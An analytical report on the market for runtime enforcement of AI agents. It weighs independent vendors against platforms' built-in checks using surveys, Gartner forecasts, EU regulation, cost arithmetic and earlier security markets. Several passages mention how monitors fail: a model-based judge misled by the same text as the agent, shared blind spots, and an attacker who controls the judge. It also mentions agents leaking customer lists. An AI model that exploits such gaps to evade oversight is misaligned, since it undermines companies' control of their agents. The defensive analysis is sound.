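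## Why might customers pay an independent vendor when platforms include enforcement?

The best reason to pay an independent vendor is to apply one set of rules to agents on several platforms, although this works only on platforms that give the vendor the access it needs. A customer might also want someone other than the platform to judge its agents, expect a specialist to do the job better, or need a supplier outside the United States. Few companies have acted on these reasons so far. In VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*, a June 2026 survey of 107 companies, 82% said their main layer of agent security came from a model or cloud provider. Products from specialists and security companies, including Zenity, HiddenLayer, CrowdStrike and Cisco, each had a share in the low single digits.

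*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals about how they secure AI. They relied most on general-purpose security tools they already had, then on features built in by AI and cloud providers, then on controls built in-house, and least on AI-specific products. This is worse for a startup than for CrowdStrike, whose software may already be among those general-purpose tools. However, the survey covers agent security in general, not only checks on tool calls, and its self-selected sample leans towards mid-sized companies, whereas Zenity sells mostly to very large ones.

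Many buyers haven't settled on a product. VentureBeat found that 59% planned to add or replace agent security tools within a year. Among companies that had experienced an incident or near miss, 42.1% planned to do so within 90 days, compared with 14.0% of the others. But buyers' shortlists also favoured platforms, with 34% considering OpenAI's controls and mid-to-high single-digit percentages considering each of Cisco, Palo Alto and Check Point's Lakera.

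### One policy across several platforms

Gartner argues that a provider's safeguards typically apply only within its own cloud. Extending a policy to another cloud depends on opt-in partnerships and developer kits, and no provider can close the gap alone, according to *Guardian Agent*, a wiki entry that quotes Gartner's February guide. Gartner therefore recommends an independent layer owned by the customer. It predicts that independent products will eventually overtake the platforms' own in capability and market share, according to *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*.

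Suppose the shop runs its support agent on AWS and a sales agent in Salesforce, and wants to limit refunds to $500 per customer per day. Each platform can enforce the limit on its own agent. A customer who gets $400 from each agent has received $800, but neither platform has a record of the other's refund. A vendor that checks both agents could keep a single total.

Customers have more reason to pay an independent vendor when no single platform has a record of everything needed to detect a violation. For example, if an agent on AWS reads the full customer list and passes it to a Salesforce agent, which then emails an outsider, each platform has a record of only part of the violation. A shared enforcement layer also saves work, because the customer can change a rule once and give its auditor one log.

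Many companies use several agent platforms. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that only 5% of organisations use a single platform, while 44% use two or three and 43% use four or more. Zenity, which sells a product for companies with several platforms, commissioned the survey. The result is still plausible, but the number of platforms doesn't show how much a company needs a common policy. A company with 200 agents on AWS and one on each of three other platforms would count among the 43%, even though AWS could check nearly all its agents.

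Copying rules onto each platform by hand also becomes harder as a company adds agents. A Salesforce survey found that companies use an average of 12 agents, and Salesforce expects that number to rise by 67% within two years, to about 20 (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). An administrator could copy a few rules for 12 agents onto three platforms by hand, but this would be impractical at a company whose staff build hundreds of agents.

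The survey also found that companies built only 30% of the agents themselves, while 36% came ready-made from online software suppliers and 34% were embedded in larger business platforms. This makes enforcement harder for independent vendors, because a company can put a gateway in front of an agent it built, but with the other 70% it can generally do only what the supplier allows.

An independent vendor faces the same limits as the platforms. The opt-ins that limit Microsoft's reach into Amazon's cloud also limit Zenity's. According to Techzine, MuleSoft, Salesforce's product for connecting software, can block an exchange of personal data but can't disable an agent that runs on Workday, because there is no protocol for managing agents on other companies' platforms. Gartner's guide also points to missing standard interfaces, according to Orchid Security's article for The Hacker News.

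Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), which assesses 23 governance products from public evidence, advises buyers to judge a product's reach separately from its authority to stop agents. A product may list every agent in a company but be able to block only a few. A buyer with agents on four platforms could ask a vendor to block the same forbidden action on each, and pay for cross-platform enforcement only where the block works.

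The platforms are also extending enforcement beyond their own agents, so a customer willing to route its agents' traffic through an independent gateway could use Microsoft's or Amazon's instead. But an independent vendor has a stronger commercial reason to support every platform equally well, because it sells no agents of its own.

Shared standards would let a startup connect to a new platform in days, without building and maintaining a separate integration. But customers could replace the startup just as easily, and a company that writes its rules in Cedar can already move many of them to AWS. Okta, which sells identity management, promotes a standard called Cross App Access for agents' access to applications. In Okta's *Survey*, 98% of decision-makers said agent controls would affect their software renewals to some degree. Okta wants software companies to adopt its protocol, so the figure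 is partly a sales argument. Still, buyers who demand such controls at renewal could open platforms to outside vendors faster than the vendors could alone.

### Should a platform judge its own agents?

Amazon and Microsoft earn money from agents and the computing behind them, so they want customers to trust agents with more work. A check that often blocks an agent makes the agent less attractive. After an accident, they also have a reason to blame the customer's settings rather than their own product. Companies hire outside auditors because of conflicts of interest like these, and Gartner's guide calls for "a neutral, trusted guardian agent layer" for similar reasons.

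Microsoft's defaults fit this suspicion because they allow suspicious or unchecked calls. But AWS has much the same incentives, and its gateway blocks anything that no rule permits. A widely reported disaster would hurt a platform too.

The conflict of interest matters most when the check involves judgement. The shop writes the $500 limit itself and can test it with 40 refunds, so the platform has little room to favour its own agent. With a model-based judge, the platform decides what counts as suspicious, and the customer can't easily tell whether the threshold is too high. If the judge and the agent use the same underlying model, a text that misleads one may also mislead the other. An outside vendor's judge may use that model too, so buyers have reason to ask which model it runs on.

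Gartner also says companies need independent products "to enforce their own specific acceptable use policies". Holistic AI, a vendor listed in the guide, quotes this alongside a prediction that through 2028 at least 80% of unauthorised agent transactions will come from breaches of companies' own policies (such as sharing too much information) rather than from attacks. If that is right, a generic attack detector will miss most unauthorised transactions, and companies need rules written for their own business. But AWS and Microsoft also let customers write their own rules.

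An outside vendor is also not fully independent when it relies on data that the platform selects, as it does with Copilot Studio's callout. A vendor with its own gateway collects its own evidence about the calls that reach it.

Independent vendors have the opposite bias, because they sell more when buyers fear agents. The survey that Zenity commissioned reports that 47% of organisations had a security incident involving an agent. VentureBeat, which sells research and conferences but not security software, found that 18% had a confirmed incident and another 36% a near miss. The samples and definitions differ, so both figures could be right. A buyer can estimate its own risk by counting incidents and near misses among its own agents.

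The vendor's product also needs supervision. According to IT Brew, Gartner's analysts warn that supervisory agents could introduce new errors and vulnerabilities, and recommend monitoring them in real time and keeping logs that nobody can alter. If a vendor's judge can stop every agent in a company, an attacker who controls the judge can also stop them all, or approve any action.

Many of the people who argue for independence gain from it. AgilePoint gives away Gartner's guide on its website and describes its own product as a "cross-platform control layer". It also helps customers build agents, so it isn't independent of those agents. Gartner lists it in the same category as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Gartner itself sells advice to buyers and sells vendors the right to distribute its reports. A call for buyers to look beyond fixed rules comes from He and colleagues, one of whom is a principal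 at a venture firm that invests in cybersecurity startups. These interests don't refute the argument, but if a buyer hears it from six vendors, all six may be repeating the same Gartner guide.

Gartner's forecasts also deserve some caution. It predicts that by 2029, independent guardian agents will let more than 70% of organisations do without almost half of their existing systems for protecting agents' activities. *Guardian Agent* calls Gartner's record on such predictions poor. By its account, Gartner forecast that three newer kinds of security product would eliminate older ones, but the older ones survived each time. The entry still accepts the case for an independent layer, because that case doesn't depend on the forecast.

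### Do specialists perform better?

A startup that sells only agent security can put all its engineers on the problem, while Microsoft's security engineers have many other products to maintain. The startup also has to respond quickly to new attacks to keep its customers. In theory, it should therefore catch more attacks, raise fewer false alarms and support new agents sooner.

The evidence on whether independent vendors move faster than platforms is mixed. GitGuardian's hooks cover three coding agents, while Microsoft's runtime protection for laptops started with two. But HiddenLayer announced its extension to coding agents about three months after Microsoft's preview. Within a year, AWS introduced its enforcement product, history-aware rules, and a service for proving limits on agents.

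A fair comparison would run an independent product and a platform's built-in check on the same agents with the same rules, and count both the attacks and the legitimate tasks each one blocked. The laboratory score F5 cites covers only hostile inputs, so it doesn't show whether a customer would do better with F5 than with Microsoft.

Independent vendors and platforms are unlikely to differ much in how well they enforce fixed rules. If both products receive every refund and apply a $500 total limit, both will block the third $199 refund. A specialist has more room to do better with rules that need facts from several platforms, or with judges that detect new kinds of attack. A vendor that works across many platforms may see an attack on one and protect its customers on another before the attack reaches them. But OpenAI, Microsoft and Google handle far more traffic, which gives them more examples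 to learn from.

He and colleagues conclude that no vendor fully solves runtime security, and that none is equally good at observing agents, tracking their behaviour, judging intent and escalating problems. *The Convergence of AI and Data Security* counts well over 100 vendors worldwide and finds that most address only a narrow part of AI or agent security. A buyer might get better protection by combining specialists, but would then have to make the products work together.

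Customers' opinions slightly favour the platforms. Companies in VentureBeat's survey rated their agent security tools, mostly from platforms, 4.2 out of 5. Larger companies, which independent vendors mainly pursue, were less satisfied than mid-sized ones (3.97 against 4.36), and more of them had suffered an incident or near miss (63% against 49%). Satisfaction is weak evidence of protection, though, because a company that hasn't been attacked can be satisfied with a check that doesn't work.

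Policy enforcement is among the capabilities security buyers request most, according to *How AI Reshaped Enterprise Security Demand in H1 2026* by Sagetap, a marketplace that introduces these buyers to vendors. A platform can meet that demand as well as a startup can.

### Location and law

Dina reports that NeuralTrust, a Barcelona startup, presents itself to European banks and governments as a non-American option. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities use legal process to obtain data controlled by a provider under US jurisdiction, even if the provider stores it in Europe. An enforcement product may handle a bank's prompts, customer records and proposed payments, so the bank can have reasons beyond national preference to care about the vendor's nationality.

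However, a European check on an American agent leaves much of the problem unsolved. If the bank's agent runs on Microsoft's cloud with an OpenAI model, both companies may already handle the data that NeuralTrust inspects. A European supplier helps a bank more if the bank also runs the agent and the model on European or in-house computers. NeuralTrust's investors include a Spanish bank, Banc Sabadell, and the European Innovation Council, a public body. These investments show interest from the kinds of institution NeuralTrust wants as customers, but they don't show that either investor has bought the product.

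The EU's AI Act creates demand for logs and human oversight but doesn't say who must supply the tools, so a company could use a platform's, an independent vendor's or its own. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and to allow human oversight. Organisations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them and keep any logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants, so a bank's lending agent could be covered, but the shop's refund agent probably wouldn't be. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, until December 2027 for most high-risk uses.

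Banks in the EU also have to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires most financial firms to give responsibility for technology risk to a control function independent enough to avoid conflicts of interest. This requirement concerns how a bank divides responsibility among its own staff, and it doesn't require an independent vendor. The bank's risk team could write the rules in AWS's policy engine and deny the team that runs the agents permission to change them.

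DORA requires banks that supervisors select for simulated attacks on their live systems to use external testers for at least every third test. It has no similar requirement for runtime enforcement.

It also requires banks to consider whether they depend too heavily on one technology supplier and to plan how they would leave suppliers of critical services. An independent vendor can use this in its pitch, because a bank that keeps its rules outside AWS can move its agents more easily. But the vendor is a technology supplier too, so the bank has to assess it, list its contract in a register, and plan for the possibility that it fails or is sold.

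### What a second supplier costs

A buyer should compare an independent product with the platform's checks rather than with no checks at all. Let *L* be the loss the company expects each year with the platform's checks running, *r* the share of that loss the extra product would prevent, and *c* its full yearly cost, including staff time and interrupted work. The product is worth buying on these grounds if

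*rL* > *c*

Suppose a company expects to lose $500,000 a year despite its platform's checks, and an independent product would prevent 30% of that loss, saving $150,000. The product is worth buying at $100,000 a year but not at $200,000. Each improvement in the platform's checks reduces the expected loss, so the same product can stop being worth its price. A company that fears a single ruinous accident might reasonably pay more than this calculation suggests.

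Independent vendors also have to compete with the platforms' low prices. A company that has bought Microsoft's top bundle pays nothing extra for Agent 365. Vendors face price pressure from free software too, as 42 of the 102 products in the Agent Security Index are open source.

Security departments are trying to use fewer vendors. The consultancy BCG surveyed about 300 security leaders and found that most had already consolidated their vendors in 18 of 24 product categories. It thinks category leaders may still succeed on their own but considers mid-sized vendors vulnerable. The research firm ETR found that the share of organisations expecting to add security vendors fell from 51% in 2024 to 35% in 2026. Lower prices may not persuade them to add one, because buyers choosing between platforms and specialist products put integration well ahead of cost, according to Futurum's *Cybersecurity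 Buyers Prioritize Integration Over Cost Savings* (2026).

ETR also found that 20% of organisations had no agent-specific security controls and only 3% had deployed them broadly, so much of the market for agent enforcement is still open. But a startup has to sell to departments that would rather not sign another contract.

A second check adds delay. Under Microsoft's one-second limit, an agent that makes 20 tool calls could wait up to 20 seconds longer, although a fast provider would add much less. A second check also adds errors and outages. If the platform's check blocks 2% of legitimate tasks and the vendor's blocks 2% of the rest, together they block 3.96%. If each system works 99.9% of the time, their outages never overlap, and either outage stops the agents, the agents are stopped for about 17.5 hours a year instead of 8.8.

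An independent vendor's check can catch harmful actions that the platform's check misses. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. Real products probably share many blind spots, since they often receive the same data and look for the same known attacks. A second check is most valuable when it uses different data or a different method, for example if the platform scans for prompt injection and the vendor enforces spending limits.

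The vendor may also hold sensitive data, which gives attackers another target. In 2026 the AI startup Mercor confirmed a breach that came through LiteLLM, which routes requests to language models, according to OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds*. LiteLLM sits between a company's systems and its models, much as an enforcement gateway does, though it isn't a dedicated enforcement product. A vendor can reduce the risk by running its software on the customer's servers and keeping as little data as possible, although history-aware rules require it to keep some.

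### Three earlier markets

Microsoft has competed with independent security vendors before, often by bundling its own product. Three of these contests show how such vendors can fare, but they involve some of the best-known survivors, so they make the odds of survival look better than they were.

Endpoint security, which protects laptops and servers, is the closest to a clear success for an independent vendor. In January 2022 Microsoft began including a basic version of Defender for Endpoint in Microsoft 365 E3, a bundle that many large companies already had. CrowdStrike, an independent, kept growing. Its revenue rose from $250 million in the financial year that ended in January 2019 to $3.95 billion in the year that ended in January 2025, even though Microsoft grew too and had the largest share of the market in 2023, at 25.8%, according to the research firm IDC.

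Some of its rivals fared worse. VMware bought Carbon Black in 2019 for $2.1 billion. BlackBerry paid $1.4 billion for Cylance the same year, and at the end of 2024 agreed to sell it for $160 million in cash plus some shares.

Agent enforcement resembles endpoint security in that a serious failure can cost far more than the product. But CrowdStrike installs its software on machines that the customer controls, whereas a vendor can't install anything alongside an agent that runs on Microsoft's servers. CrowdStrike could also point to public tests by the non-profit MITRE, which has published evaluations of endpoint products since 2018. Both CrowdStrike and Microsoft took part in the first round. An agent-security startup has a harder time proving that its product is better than Microsoft's.

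CrowdStrike's history also shows how much risk customers will accept from an outside vendor. In July 2024, one of its updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's revenue still grew 29% that financial year. Microsoft responded partly by developing a way for security products to run outside the Windows kernel, so even a vendor this large has to adapt when the platform changes its design.

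Workforce identity is the second market. Okta gives employees one login for all their work applications. Microsoft offers much the same through Entra ID, called Azure Active Directory until 2023, and includes versions of it in its business bundles. Okta's revenue still rose from $260 million in the year to January 2018 to $2.61 billion in the year to January 2025, when it made its first annual profit, though growth had slowed to 15% by then. One Identity bought OneLogin, a smaller competitor, in 2021, and a private equity firm bought another, Ping Identity, for $2.8 billion in 2022. Neither buyer ran a major cloud platform, so customers still had other independent products to choose from.

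Okta's success supports the argument for one policy across many platforms. Okta connects to thousands of applications from different companies, which is useful to customers that don't use Microsoft for everything. Application makers adopted common login protocols because their customers demanded them, and this let Okta connect without a special agreement for every product. Agent vendors have MCP for tool calls, but no equally common way to interrupt an agent on another company's platform.

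Okta is also harder for its customers to remove than an enforcement vendor would be at first. If a company removes Okta, its employees can't log in until it has connected every application to something else, whereas its Copilot Studio agents keep working if it switches off an outside check. An enforcement vendor would be harder to remove if it held the company's rules, approval records and agent credentials.

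Okta now wants to sell the same neutrality for agents. Forrester reported in October that Okta plans to become a control plane for AI agents, meaning a central place to manage them, but found the details of agent governance unclear. If Okta succeeds, agent-security startups will face a large independent competitor as well as the platforms. Customers may also remember that an attacker breached Okta's support system in 2023 and accessed files belonging to 134 of them. Okta's revenue kept growing afterwards, so buyers evidently thought the product was worth the risk of sharing data with another company.

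Cloud access security brokers are the most worrying precedent for startups. These products check what employees do with online applications, for example by stopping someone from uploading a customer list to a personal storage account. Gartner defined the category in 2012, and large companies soon bought most of the startups in it:

| Buyer | Startup | Year of announcement | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
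| Microsoft | Adallom | 2015 | Undisclosed |
| Blue Coat | Elastica | 2015 | $280 million |
| Cisco | CloudLock | 2016 | $293 million |
| Oracle | Palerra | 2016 | Undisclosed |
| McAfee | Skyhigh Networks | 2017 | Undisclosed |
| Forcepoint | Bitglass | 2021 | Undisclosed |

Brokers were technically very similar to agent enforcement products. A broker could route employees' traffic through its own servers and block an upload, much as an agent gateway blocks a tool call. It could also connect through an interface provided by the application, which was easier to set up but limited the broker to the data and powers that the application's maker allowed. Vendors that use callouts have accepted a similar trade-off, but a callout can stop an action before it happens, whereas brokers that connected through an application's interface could usually act only afterward.

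Microsoft's purchase of Adallom also shows that a platform vendor can cover other companies' applications. The product Microsoft built from Adallom's technology still covers applications from companies including Salesforce and Google. A customer could therefore get cross-platform coverage from a platform vendor, which Microsoft now hopes to offer with Agent 365.

Netskope is the main exception. It started as a broker in 2012 and stayed independent, but it added web filtering, remote access and other network security, so the broker became one feature among several. Gartner later treated the broker as one part of a wider category. Netskope listed its shares in September 2025 at a value of about $7.3 billion. It had annual recurring revenue of $707 million but was still losing money, with a net loss of about $170 million for the previous half-year.

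Agent enforcement could develop differently because an agent can issue refunds or delete a database by itself. A company therefore has more to gain from a good check than it did from a broker, which mostly stopped employees from putting data in the wrong place. But the brokers' customers generally controlled the laptops and networks that employees used to reach those applications. When a platform hosts both the agent and its tools, the customer may have no similar place for an outside vendor to install its checks.
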